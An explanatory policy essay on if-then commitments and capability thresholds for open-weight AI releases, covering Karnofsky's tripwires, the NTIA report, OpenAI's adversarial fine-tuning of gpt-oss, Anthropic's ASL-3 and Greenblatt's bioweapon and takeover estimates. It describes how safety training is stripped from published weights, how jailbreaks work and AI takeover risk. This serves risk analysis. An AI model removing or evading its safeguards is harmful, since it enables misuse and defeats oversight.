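# If-then commitments and capability thresholds for releasing open-weight AI models

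## The dispute over open weights and Carnegie's conditional proposal

In AI policy, an if-then commitment is a promise or rule that if a model has a specified dangerous capability, it will not be released until specified protections are in place. Holden Karnofsky explained the idea for newcomers in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, published in September 2024 by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already written policies of roughly this form for models that they keep on their own servers. Karnofsky suggested, more tentatively, that the same form might help with a dispute, ongoing since early 2023, over whether companies should publish their models for anyone to download.

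### What publishing the weights does

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts until the model turns inputs, such as questions, into useful outputs. Producing them takes a great deal of money and computing power, but copying them costs almost nothing. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Meta's Llama models were the best-known example in 2024. The developer of a closed model, such as those behind ChatGPT, keeps the weights and sells or grants access over the internet. Some developers also publish training data and code, and licences vary widely, but CSET, a research centre on security and technology at Georgetown University, classifies a model as open or closed by whether its weights are available.

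Most of what people like and dislike about open models follows from their availability. A university group can study one without a company's permission, and a small firm can adapt one to its own data. Neither has to depend on the few companies rich enough to train such systems from scratch. Fraudsters and hostile states can also study and adapt these models, and the developer has no reliable way to detect this or revoke their access.

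Publication is also final. In CSET's words, "Once opened, a model cannot later be closed or effectively contained." A developer can take down its own copy and ask hosting sites to do the same, but everyone who has downloaded the file still has it and can pass it on.

Most safeguards, the measures that stop users from getting dangerous help, can be removed or avoided once a model's weights are released. Some run alongside the model on the developer's servers, such as filters that check requests and systems that watch for abuse, and anyone who runs the model on their own machine can leave them out. Refusal training, which teaches a model to turn down dangerous requests, works by adjusting the weights, so anyone who has the weights can adjust them again, often with a short bout of further training on examples of compliance. Karnofsky points to experiments in which Simon Lermen, Pranav Gade and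 colleagues cheaply undid the safety training in two sizes of Llama 2-Chat, one of Meta's chat models. So progress against jailbreaks (wordings that get a model to break its own rules) does not carry over to open models. Even a jailbreak-proof model could lose its refusals soon after publication, at least with the techniques of 2024.

### Judging by present harm or by later models

Few people in the dispute deny any of this. Those who favour open release tend to start with existing models and ask what harm they have done, while those who want limits tend to start with models nobody has built yet. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, whom CSET quotes, called the benefits of open platforms "overwhelming" and thought proprietary systems the larger danger in the short term. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, accepted that open-sourcing had brought net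 benefits for most software and AI so far, but argued that some highly capable models of the near future could be dangerous enough for the risks of releasing them openly to outweigh the benefits.

Both sides could be right, and CSET noted that some people who support releasing the weights of today's models may oppose releasing those of later ones. The difficulty is deciding before the evidence is available.

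*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects several arguments for delaying new AI regulation. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted regulators to keep to the existing rules until they understood AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of existing tools. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued that estimates of the probability of catastrophe from human-level AI are not meaningful because there is no past data to calibrate them.

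Casper and colleagues answer that the available evidence is skewed. Companies disclose what suits them, researchers study what is easy to measure, and unprecedented harms produce no evidence until they happen. They point out that nine successful space shuttle launches helped engineers discount warnings before the *Challenger* disaster, and that tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more research to delay regulation. The history of those companies can show only that people abuse the demand for evidence, so Casado's argument still has to be judged on its merits.

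The case against waiting for evidence of harm before acting is stronger for open weights than for AI in general, because a release can't be undone. A developer can withdraw a closed model or tighten its filters if it starts doing damage, but evidence of damage from an open model can only inform the next release. However, a ban on publishing weights would also cut off much of the research that would produce this evidence.

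### The Bellagio paper

In late April 2024, the Carnegie Endowment brought together people from several sides of the open-weights debate for structured discussions at the Rockefeller Foundation's centre in Bellagio, Italy. The resulting paper, *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024), was published in July and lists seven points of what it calls emerging consensus and seventeen open questions. Its eighteen signatories included staff of Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Hugging Face, which hosts open models, and EleutherAI, which promotes open AI research. The law professor Lawrence Lessig, the former US homeland security secretary Janet Napolitano and Helen Toner of CSET also signed. They all signed as individuals, and the paper states that its points don't commit them or their employers to anything. No one from a Chinese developer signed, which looks like a larger gap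 now than it did then.

The group agreed that open models are a positive part of the field and will continue to exist alongside closed ones. They also agreed that a few models, mostly future ones, could pose risks that warrant tighter release, and they recommended "precautionary friction" for those. One form is staged release, in which a developer gives access to a few users first and widens it as evidence accumulates.

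They thought release decisions should weigh marginal risk against marginal benefit, but they did not settle which baseline to measure these from. A search engine is one possible baseline, and they acknowledged that there are others. The choice matters because a model that seems alarming compared with a library can seem harmless compared with the open models already in circulation.

The signatories found no compelling evidence that any major AI company had released an open model that, in retrospect, it clearly should not have. This was a real concession from the more worried members of the group, but the signatories called the judgment "tentative at best" because nobody yet knew how to assess the overall impact of a release. They also excluded small models, some of which people build specifically to do harm. The finding applies mainly to the models of early 2024, and many more have been released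 in the two years since.

Three of the open questions concern thresholds. Question 9 is how well the first company thresholds were working. The group credited them with raising the standing of evaluation staff inside the companies and with giving the British and South Korean governments something concrete to negotiate from before the May 2024 Seoul summit, where sixteen companies promised to publish thresholds of their own. But the thresholds were abstract, their internal enforcement was vague, and commercial interests could influence how a company interpreted them. Question 10 is whether thresholds should be numbers or descriptions in words. A number, such as the amount of computing power used in training, is easy to check but may mislead, while a description adapts better but leaves room for a developer to interpret it in a way that avoids the commitment. Question 11 is what responses are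 possible besides publishing or withholding a model's weights. Examples include safeguards that are harder to remove, encrypted weights, and investment in defences against biological and cyber attacks.

Elsewhere, the paper records a more fundamental disagreement about what better capability evaluations, tests of whether a model has or is near a dangerous ability, could settle. Some participants hoped they would show how close models had come to a danger zone. Others expected people to keep disputing where the danger zone lies, however good the tests. If the second group is right, a threshold would change what people argue about without ending the dispute.

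### Karnofsky's general form

Karnofsky helped develop if-then commitments in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. He later moved to Anthropic, and he revised the idea in 2026. In the 2024 version, a developer commits to having mitigations Y in place if a model has capability X, and to delaying deployment or development until they are. He calls the level of capability that triggers this requirement a tripwire, though "capability threshold" is the more common term. His example is a model that can walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. A company can adopt such a commitment voluntarily, and a regulator could in principle enforce one.

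An if-then commitment is attractive because people can accept it without agreeing on when, or whether, a dangerous capability will arrive. Those who expect the capability soon can accept the commitment because it should bring serious protections soon, while those who expect it in decades, or never, can accept it because it should require little beyond running tests.

The conditional proposal can settle only disagreements about timing. Two people may both expect the dangerous capability next year and still disagree about whether withholding a model is worth what the public would lose, and no trigger would settle that disagreement. Karnofsky also concedes that the framework suits a small number of discrete catastrophes better than risks that build up over many small incidents. The framework therefore leaves out a fair part of the case against open models in 2024, which included scams and the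 sexual deepfakes that people were already making with them.

Karnofsky writes that "there is a case for" a commitment not to openly release a model that crosses the threshold, because anyone can remove the safeguards from published weights. But he adds that open models have especially large potential benefits, including research on AI risk by people who do not depend on an AI company for access. Some catastrophic risks might therefore justify better security and tighter deployment for a closed model without justifying a decision to withhold an open one. He calls it "an open question" whether any particular if-then commitment makes sense for open models.

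Karnofsky argued that the general framework might help move people from debating whether open models are good or bad to asking where the tripwires are and how to test for them. He did not propose that dangerous models stay closed. He had some reason to think that open developers would listen. By his account, Meta's representatives had said that the company was not committed to releasing weights in every case and was working on "no-go lines".

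The hedge follows from the limited safeguards available to open developers. A closed developer whose model crosses a threshold can add filters, monitoring and stronger security, and still sell the product. None of these hold once the weights are released, so for an open developer the "then" part of the commitment comes close to "do not publish", and a rule that strict needs a more reliable trigger.

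### The American government's version

On 30 July 2024, a week after the Bellagio paper, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, reached a similar position in a report on models with widely available weights. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 had called for the report. NTIA considered whether to restrict the weights, monitor the field while keeping the capacity to respond, or accept and promote openness, and it chose monitoring. Its *Open Model Weights Report* concluded that the evidence was insufficient to establish either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be.

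NTIA's *Recommendations* divide the monitoring into three steps: collect evidence, evaluate it, and act if needed. For each risk, the government would keep one or more leading indicators, a threshold for each indicator, and a set of possible responses, ranging from limits on physical materials to pre-release licensing or a ban on distribution. When an indicator reached its threshold, the government would "consider" intervening, a weaker verb than Karnofsky's "must". It would restrict access only if marginal risks substantially outweighed marginal benefits.

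NTIA's most useful idea is probably the "policymaking runway", the time between when leading closed models gain a capability and when open models match it. Nobody can recall a capability once it is in open circulation, so restrictions work best before then. Closed models therefore serve as an early warning, and officials have the length of the runway to act on it. NTIA admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of these risks. It also admitted, as Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) noted, that its report offered "relatively little insight" into future open models.

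The plan soon lost its political support. President Trump revoked Biden's order on taking office in January 2025, according to the law firm Covington's *The White House Sets Forth Vision for AI Procurement and Deployment* (2025). A second order, published in the Federal Register (2025), told officials to review everything done under Biden's. The administration's AI Action Plan then made encouraging open-weight models a federal aim, according to Paul Hastings' *White House Releases AI Action Plan*.

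Governments are still collecting some evidence on open models. In July 2026, American and British government institutes published a joint test of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, an advanced Chinese open model. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a benchmark of whether a model, given a software vulnerability, can build a working attack on it. NTIA had wanted a threshold and a list of responses for each such measurement. The voluntary testing framework that the White House drew up that summer supplies neither for open models. It covers only closed models and disclaims any restriction on open ones after their release, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) cited people who said officials might extend it later. The text was still unpublished in September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models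 remains hidden* reported.

### The evidence-based blueprint

The other parallel proposal came from academics, many of them wary of early regulation. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* in September 2024, during the fight over SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most advanced models. They asked that any "highly committal" policy meet a high standard of evidence. They also called on researchers and officials to draw up a blueprint that maps conditions, such as "specific model capabilities" or "specific demonstrated harms", to candidate responses, so that people who disagree about which conditions are likely could still agree on what to do if they occurred.

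Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, pointed out that this is very nearly an if-then commitment, and that it lets the evidence camp regulate before a disaster, because a test result can count as evidence. The blueprint does resemble an if-then commitment, but it doesn't specify which sort of condition should count. A rule that takes effect only after demonstrated harm comes too late for the model that caused it, if that model's weights are public.

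Casper and colleagues were more critical. They called the article's four milestones (a taxonomy of risks, research on marginal risk, a taxonomy of interventions, and the blueprint itself) "unworkably vague", and worried that others could use such an agenda to stall. They also objected that five of the seventeen authors had industry ties that the article did not disclose, including one who was Meta's vice president of AI research. A note added that October disclosed that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but did not name them. The complaint about vagueness is more serious, because none of the milestones specifies a capability, a test, or a level at which a response would begin. Karnofsky had at least written out one such condition in full, for advice on chemical and biological weapons.

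## Setting a capability threshold and testing an open-weight model against it

Karnofsky wrote out one condition in full, which concerns advice on chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses this threshold if it can advise a malicious person interactively, as a human expert might, well enough to give that person a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. In the notes to his primer for the Carnegie Endowment, he says the person would probably have a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, but no deep expertise. A substantial chance might be anything above 10 percent.

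Karnofsky is concerned that a model able to stand in for an expert would let many more people build such a weapon. Few people have the expertise today, and very few of them want to use it. The details of the threshold determine which models cross it. Weaker models would cross it if the imagined novice had five years and $5 million, and fewer models would if the chance of success had to exceed 50 percent. Karnofsky offered his figures as examples and did not derive them. He also left open how much damage counts as catastrophic, though he mentioned Covid-19, with an estimated $13.8 trillion in lost output, as a reference point.

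### Choosing what to test for

Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), published three months later, is more definite about damage. It gives five criteria for a good threshold. First, there should be a plausible account of how the capability would add to the risks society already faces. Second, protections against it should be hard enough to build that a developer has to prepare them in advance, since a developer can apply an easy fix as soon as a risk looks possible. Third, without those protections, there should be a nontrivial likelihood of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial likelihood of one costing more than $10 billion. Fourth, the description should be specific enough to guide the design of a very demanding test. Fifth, the capability should be one that might emerge fairly soon.

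The damage marks exclude a lot. The NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, among the most expensive on record, cost about $10 billion by the estimate Karnofsky cites. He leaves out AI-assisted fraud because banks would probably improve their defences before the losses grew that large. Six capabilities remain on his list:

- advising a nonexpert on making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon;
- raising a moderately resourced state's chemical or biological weapons programme to the level of a team of top experts;
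- raising such a state's hacking operations to the level of the best intelligence services;
- greatly speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable software vulnerabilities;
- greatly increasing the number of people a professional persuasion campaign can sway per dollar;
- automating AI research, or greatly accelerating it.

Karnofsky thought the case for the two hacking thresholds was probably weaker than the case for some of the others, and he admitted that nobody had yet published an in-depth analysis of the threat behind any of the six. He also disclosed that he was married to the president of Anthropic and, through her, had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI, which make most of their money from closed models.

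Karnofsky wrote the list for AI models in general, and the second criterion works differently for open ones. A filter on a company's servers may control a risk so easily that no threshold is needed, but the same risk may need one if the company publishes the weights. A list for open models could therefore be longer than his, although the larger benefits of openness are a reason to set the damage cutoffs higher.

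### From the ideal experiment to the question set

To find out whether a model has crossed the first threshold, a tester would ideally recruit determined novices and tell them to build and release the weapon. One group would have search engines and textbooks, and the other would also have the model. The tester would then compare how many in each group succeeded. Nobody can run this experiment, so Karnofsky describes a series of substitutes, each cheaper and less informative than the last.

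The closest substitute is a laboratory study in which novices attempt safe tasks that resemble the hardest parts of the real task. Such studies are expensive and take months. Alternatively, a human expert can play the part of a future AI model and advise novices over a chat service. This shows where advice helps most, and the transcripts can be used to write quicker tests, but it doesn't test an actual model. The cheapest tests, which were also the most common when Karnofsky was writing, are sets of questions about chemistry or biology.

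Question sets are much easier than the real task, so a poor score is more informative than a good one. A model that can't answer biology questions is very unlikely to guide a novice through months of laboratory work, but one that answers them all correctly might still be of little use to someone whose cells keep dying. Question sets therefore reassured people while models were weak, and they provide less reassurance as more models pass them.

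Karnofsky proposes the limit evaluation, the hardest test of a capability that someone could in principle run within about a year. For the weapons threshold, the model would have to guide an amateur through every step of a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. Developers could use this test as a standard for designing others that are easier to run, without running it on every model. Any ability a model would need to pass the limit evaluation is useful to test for early. A model that passed might still lack the dangerous capability in the real world, but there would be no practical way left to find out. Karnofsky argues that the developer should then act as though there is a strong possibility that the model has the capability, which counts against releasing it.

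A model that fails a test may pass it with better instructions, more tools or further training, so testers try to draw out its best possible performance, a process called elicitation. As a further precaution, a buffer makes the protections compulsory when tests suggest that a model is near the threshold, without waiting for proof that it has crossed. Testers also have to check whether a model looks capable only because it has memorised similar problems from its training data.

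### Testing a model that nobody can recall

A developer can't add protections to an open-weight model after releasing it, so the test has to cover what other people could turn the model into, at release and for as long as copies circulate.

The novice in Karnofsky's example probably couldn't retrain a large model, but doesn't need to. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that running and retraining the largest open models takes substantial computing power and expertise, but that anyone who does it can pass the altered copy on to many others. So the tester has to assume that a skilled team will retrain the model and an unskilled person will use the result.

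Later improvements are harder to allow for. Better training methods and tools may raise a model's abilities years after its release, and nobody can measure the effect of a method that doesn't exist yet, so a developer can only widen the buffer. Tse and colleagues, from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese open-model developer Z.AI, conclude that developers need to set their triggers "more conservatively" for open release. They also write that risk thresholds specific to open-weight models "have not yet been articulated", so developers still lack the most important number for this purpose two years after the Carnegie papers.

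OpenAI ran a test of this kind in August 2025, before releasing gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company asked whether hostile retraining could raise the larger model to "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in hacking, and whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models as a group. High is the threshold in OpenAI's safety policy. In biology, a model reaches it if it can give novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, towards creating a known biological threat.

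In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with skilled staff and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain gpt-oss extensively but could not build such a model from scratch. They made two hostile versions of gpt-oss, one for biology and one for hacking, and kept both private. They compared both versions with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below High. They also compared the biology version with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

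In biology, the hostile version scored one point above o3 on one of OpenAI's tests and below it on the others. On tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it matched o3 on average and scored about three to five points above DeepSeek's model. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. It scored below o3 on every hacking test, and none of the models broke through a simulated network without hints. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of the ordinary version of gpt-oss. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High even after retraining, and the company released it.

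This is much better evidence than a test of the released version alone, because a refusal from that version doesn't show what the model could do after someone modified it. The comparison is flawed because Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the rival open models, but this flaw helps OpenAI's case, since the true gap between those models and gpt-oss was probably smaller than the one they measured.

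The main weakness is that OpenAI itself decided where the High threshold was and that o3 fell below it. By then it was already treating ChatGPT Agent, a newer closed product, as High in biology. The margin below High may have been small. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that on one of the tests, which covered practical biological know-how, the best models, including open ones, scored within five percentage points of the estimate for human experts. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that their training data was limited, their tools were simple and most of their tests were harmless stand-ins. They also thought that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at the same pace. Their result applies to one model from mid-2025 and the retraining methods of that time.

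### Whether risk belongs to the model

Some supporters of open release object to testing models in isolation. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that whether a model is safe depends mostly on where and how people use it. A phishing email is an ordinary email with a malicious link, and the model that writes it may never see the link. Information about pathogens is already on the internet. Most bioterrorists would fail at obtaining materials, keeping cells alive in a laboratory or spreading the result. The questions they would ask along the way are mostly ordinary biology questions, so a model that could never help them would have to refuse all help with bioengineering. Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences outside the model, for example in email scanners.

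If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a capability test alone can't show that a release is dangerous. Karnofsky partly agrees. His ideal experiment has a control group, and he notes that strict enough controls on materials such as synthetic DNA could make a weapon infeasible to build even with expert advice. A threshold is best read as a claim about a model under current conditions, and someone has to revise it as defences improve or fail. Testers can still measure how much a model helps a defined person do a defined task. Narayanan and Kapoor want such measurements as early warning for the people who build defences. They want outsiders to do the testing, because a developer that finds a dangerous use it can't prevent has to either admit to it or not release the model, and so may prefer not to look.

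The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* that some protections make sense in the model and others in its surroundings, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. The surroundings matter more than usual for open-weight models, because defences there still work after the weights are published. However, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that a closed developer can review its users' past requests to identify abuse, an advantage that an open developer gives up.

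### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

They propose measuring marginal risk, using a six-step method from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. An analyst identifies the threat and the people behind it, describes the risk that exists without open models, describes the defences that exist without them, gathers evidence of the risk that open models add, assesses how easily new defences could deal with that added risk, and states the remaining uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of the studies incomplete.

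The method can produce findings unfavorable to open models. Kapoor and colleagues found a considerable marginal risk from sexual images made without the subject's consent, and a low one from automated searches for software vulnerabilities. They made the second judgment in February 2024, assuming that defenders would keep better access than attackers to the best tools, so it needs redoing for the far stronger models of 2026. They also warned that their method is not a complete guide to release decisions, since it can't weigh risks against benefits or cover dangers nobody has thought of.

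A bigger problem is the choice of baseline. Suppose that a novice with a search engine and textbooks has a 2 percent chance of making the weapon, and that developers agree to publish any model that adds no more than one percentage point to what the best existing open model allows. If each release adds the full point, the chance is 3 percent after the first release and 10 percent after the eighth. Every release follows the rule, but the chance is five times the original, and the ninth release will take it past Karnofsky's line. If the developers had measured from the original 2 percent and allowed three points in total, they would not have published the fourth model.

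Still, the developer of the eighth model could reasonably argue that because the seventh is already in circulation, withholding the eighth would prevent only one point of risk, while the public would lose the model's other benefits. The moving baseline correctly measures what one release adds, but it doesn't limit the total risk from all the releases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that increases that each look acceptable can compound, and Wallace and colleagues raised the same concern about their own method. Almost any model would eventually pass a marginal test without a ceiling, provided that progress came in small enough steps. OpenAI's pair of questions is a sensible answer, since the first sets a fixed ceiling and the second measures the added risk.

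### The grey zone

People who want stricter limits have the opposite complaint, that failing to find a capability in testing doesn't prove the model lacks it. Karnofsky conceded in 2024 that testers would probably never be able to rule out a threshold capability completely, and that the framework was unlikely to be cautious enough for people who think the risks are huge and imminent.

Anthropic's policy required stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for any model that had reached a capability threshold or that the company could not show to be sufficiently far below it. ASL-3 adds filters to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and tightens security for the model's weights. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 as the first model with these protections. The company had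 not established that the model needed them, but *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that the policy allowed it to err on the side of caution, and that it might remove or adjust the protections if further testing showed the model was below the threshold.

Further testing did not settle the question. A revised *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect at Anthropic in February 2026. Karnofsky, who by then worked there, wrote at the time that the company had activated ASL-3 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He called this uncertain state a grey zone. He thought it had been a mistake to imagine a single threshold that models would cross early enough for companies to avoid imposing serious risk, but late enough for a campaign for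 global action to have a realistic chance.

Karnofsky did not name the trial and described its results as forthcoming. It may be the one reported six days earlier in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), although neither text mentions the other. Either way, the trial in that paper is the closest public equivalent to Karnofsky's laboratory substitute. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that together model making a virus. Half had only the internet, and half also had the leading models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, including Opus 4, without the filters that block dangerous requests. The trial's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

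Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks and got further through the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a post hoc analysis and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

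The trial was too small to show that the models were below the threshold. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 percent, and with so few successes they would probably have missed even a doubling of the odds. If the true success rate with AI had been exactly 10 percent, Karnofsky's threshold, a group of 77 would still have produced four or fewer successes about one time in ten. The tasks left out much of the real job, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which suggests that the result overstates the danger. But the participants had two months where Karnofsky's novice has six, and many used the models poorly, which suggests that it understates the danger.

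Cheaper tests gave more alarming results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. A developer relying on those tasks would conclude that AI helps novices a great deal, while one relying on the laboratory trial could conclude that it helps little or not at all. The laboratory trial deserves more weight because it is closer to the real danger, but it took eight weeks to run and about six more months to publish, by which time the models it tested were out of date.

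Anthropic didn't have to settle the question, because it could sell Opus 4 with the extra protections switched on. If a developer wants to publish the weights of a model whose risk is uncertain, it can do so straight away if its critics have to show that the risk is high, but the model stays unpublished, perhaps for years, if the developer has to show that the risk is low.

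## What happens to the weights when a model crosses the threshold

In an example from Karnofsky's primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a developer has a model that can coach a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. The developer may offer the model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined user from getting the dangerous advice, and may keep the weights only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that can't do both should not deploy the model or "even store" it. In practice, that probably means pausing development when tests first show a model getting close to this capability.

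He suggests having a red team, a group of testers, try to extract the advice and approve the safeguards only if the attempts fail. Security is harder to certify, because a single weakness can defeat many good practices. Google DeepMind and Anthropic both drew on guidelines from RAND, an American research organisation, on how much security is needed to protect weights from different kinds of attacker.

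Publishing the weights defeats both protections because anyone can then download them, including people who will remove the safeguards. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) reports that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without its guardrails appeared after OpenAI released it. For an open developer, the commitment therefore amounts to not publishing a model that crosses the threshold.

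One kind of safeguard that might survive publication is removing the dangerous knowledge from the model itself. Karnofsky mentioned this in 2024 but worried that developers might not find all the relevant training data, that taking it out might make the model worse at chemistry and biology in general, and that removing anything they had missed would mean repeating an expensive training run.

### A higher threshold for openness

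Karnofsky holds that a risk might justify guarding a closed model but not withholding an open one, which implies two thresholds. Suppose H is the yearly harm expected from a model with no working safeguards, P is the yearly cost of protecting it on a company's servers, and B is the yearly benefit the public would lose by having guarded access instead of the weights. If the protections stop nearly all the harm, a closed developer should install them once H exceeds P, and an open developer should withhold the weights once H exceeds B. Karnofsky also remarks that open models have especially large benefits, which in these terms means B may be well above P. When H falls between P and B, a closed model needs guarding but an open one may still be worth publishing.

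Setting a higher threshold for open models than for closed ones partly undermines the lower threshold. Once somebody publishes the weights of a model that falls between the two, a terrorist can use it, and the filters on closed models of the same ability protect very little.

Release is permanent, however, so H for a published model includes harm in later years, when people have better ways of retraining it. This is why Tse and colleagues want open developers to act on earlier warning signs. The two positions are compatible, since the threshold for open release can be higher and still need a wider safety margin below it. Karnofsky did not say where that threshold was.

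### Greenblatt's estimate

Soon after the release of Claude Opus 4, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) estimated in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* that publishing models that significantly help amateurs make bioweapons would cause around 100,000 more expected deaths a year than keeping them closed behind good safeguards. At $1 million to $10 million per life, a range meant to cover the wider economic damage of pandemics, the harm is $100 billion to $1 trillion a year.

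Greenblatt's stated inputs don't quite produce 100,000 annual deaths. He takes Covid-19 to have killed about 30 million people, and thinks these open models would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". But 0.1 percent of 30 million is only 30,000. Reaching 100,000 requires an added chance of about 0.33 percent a year, an average pandemic that kills 100 million people, or a smaller increase in both, such as 0.15 percent and 67 million. Greenblatt says that the possible death tolls have a heavy tail and that one attack could inspire others, so deadlier events may account for the gap, but he doesn't show the calculation. He calls the estimate quite uncertain, largely because it depends on the number of people who would attempt bioterrorism and are at least slightly competent.

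For scale, a reader who replied to the post noted that epidemics killed an average of 0.0287 percent of the world's population a year between 1900 and 2023, which would be about 2.4 million people today. Another 100,000 deaths would be an increase of about 4 percent.

Greenblatt doubts that the ordinary benefits of openness are worth $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. To be worth that much, openness would have to add 0.1 to 1 percent to economic output beyond what the same model would add if closed. With 30,000 deaths instead of 100,000, the required gain falls to between 0.03 and 0.3 percent. There is little evidence on the size of the benefit. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites an estimate that open-source software as a whole will contribute about 2.2 percent to national output in the long run, but acknowledges that studies of open-weight models are limited.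 If open models above the threshold were worth even a twentieth as much as open-source software, they would exceed the 0.1 percent at the low end of Greenblatt's range. His doubt is reasonable, but these estimates are not enough to confirm or reject it.

Greenblatt still would not campaign against publishing such models, because he thinks the resulting reduction in later risks probably outweighs the deaths from bioweapons. His reasoning has little to do with economic output. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30 percent, and he expects takeover and other AI-related causes to kill perhaps 20 percent of people, averaged over possible outcomes. Published weights help safety research by letting people outside the AI companies retrain models, study their internals and run versions without refusals. They also show the public what AI can do.

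He doesn't give the arithmetic, but it can be reconstructed. Twenty percent of 8.2 billion people is about 1.6 billion expected deaths. A year of open release that causes 100,000 deaths breaks even if it lowers that toll by one part in 16,000. But if openness makes takeover even very slightly more likely, the same arithmetic weighs against his conclusion. He concedes that published weights also help outsiders make AI more capable, which he thinks is probably bad on balance. His conclusion therefore depends on the direction of a tiny effect that would be very hard to measure. Anyone who puts the risk of takeover near zero has only the economic comparison to go on.

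Greenblatt calls open release at this level "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit, and thinks a company that released weights without approval from an impartial and legitimate body would be acting aggressively. He wants people to hold companies to the thresholds they have already adopted, but advises against pressing other companies to promise not to release weights at this level, because open models are popular and the fight would be politically damaging. He also says the benefits of open weights would be much smaller if AI companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models.

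Greenblatt's own threshold for open release is higher than the ability to advise a novice on a known weapon. He thinks release will probably be harmful once models can significantly speed up AI research, perhaps making algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast, or can copy themselves and adapt without human help. He also expects release to be more straightforwardly bad once models speed up research into new bioweapons, though he is less certain about this. These capabilities indicate roughly where Karnofsky's separate threshold would be, at least for someone who shares Greenblatt's view of takeover.

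### Between publishing and withholding

Özcan and her co-authors at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, propose tiers of access instead of a choice between fully open and fully closed models. Each model would be as open as its developer can show to be safe. Most models would stay freely downloadable. When an advanced model exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value, only credentialed researchers could download it, much as UK Biobank gives its medical data only to approved users. Other people could use a sandbox, where they can experiment with a model without holding the file. A model that its developer cannot release safely "must not be released at all".

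Özcan and colleagues' scheme adds useful options for what to do when a model crosses a threshold, but they don't say which capabilities belong in which tier. They leave the thresholds to government AI safety institutes, working with specialists in fields such as chemical weapons.

With vetted downloads, a leak from a single laboratory would have the same effect as publishing the weights, whereas a leak from a medical database such as UK Biobank would hurt the people whose records were in it. Every approved laboratory would therefore need the security that Karnofsky asks of the developer, which would be a demanding standard for a university.

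Sandboxes avoid this problem because the weights stay with the developer. They could also justify a lower threshold for withholding weights, because the public would lose less if safety researchers could still retrain the model and inspect its internals on the developer's machines. But a sandbox doesn't help a small firm that wants to stop depending on the developer, and the developer could deny its critics access.

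The main benefit of a staged release is extra time, which is useful if testers use it to find a problem or software makers use it to fix the flaws that the model has learned to exploit. But the last stage is as permanent as immediate publication, so the developer has to decide beforehand what evidence would make it stop the release.

### Filtering the training data

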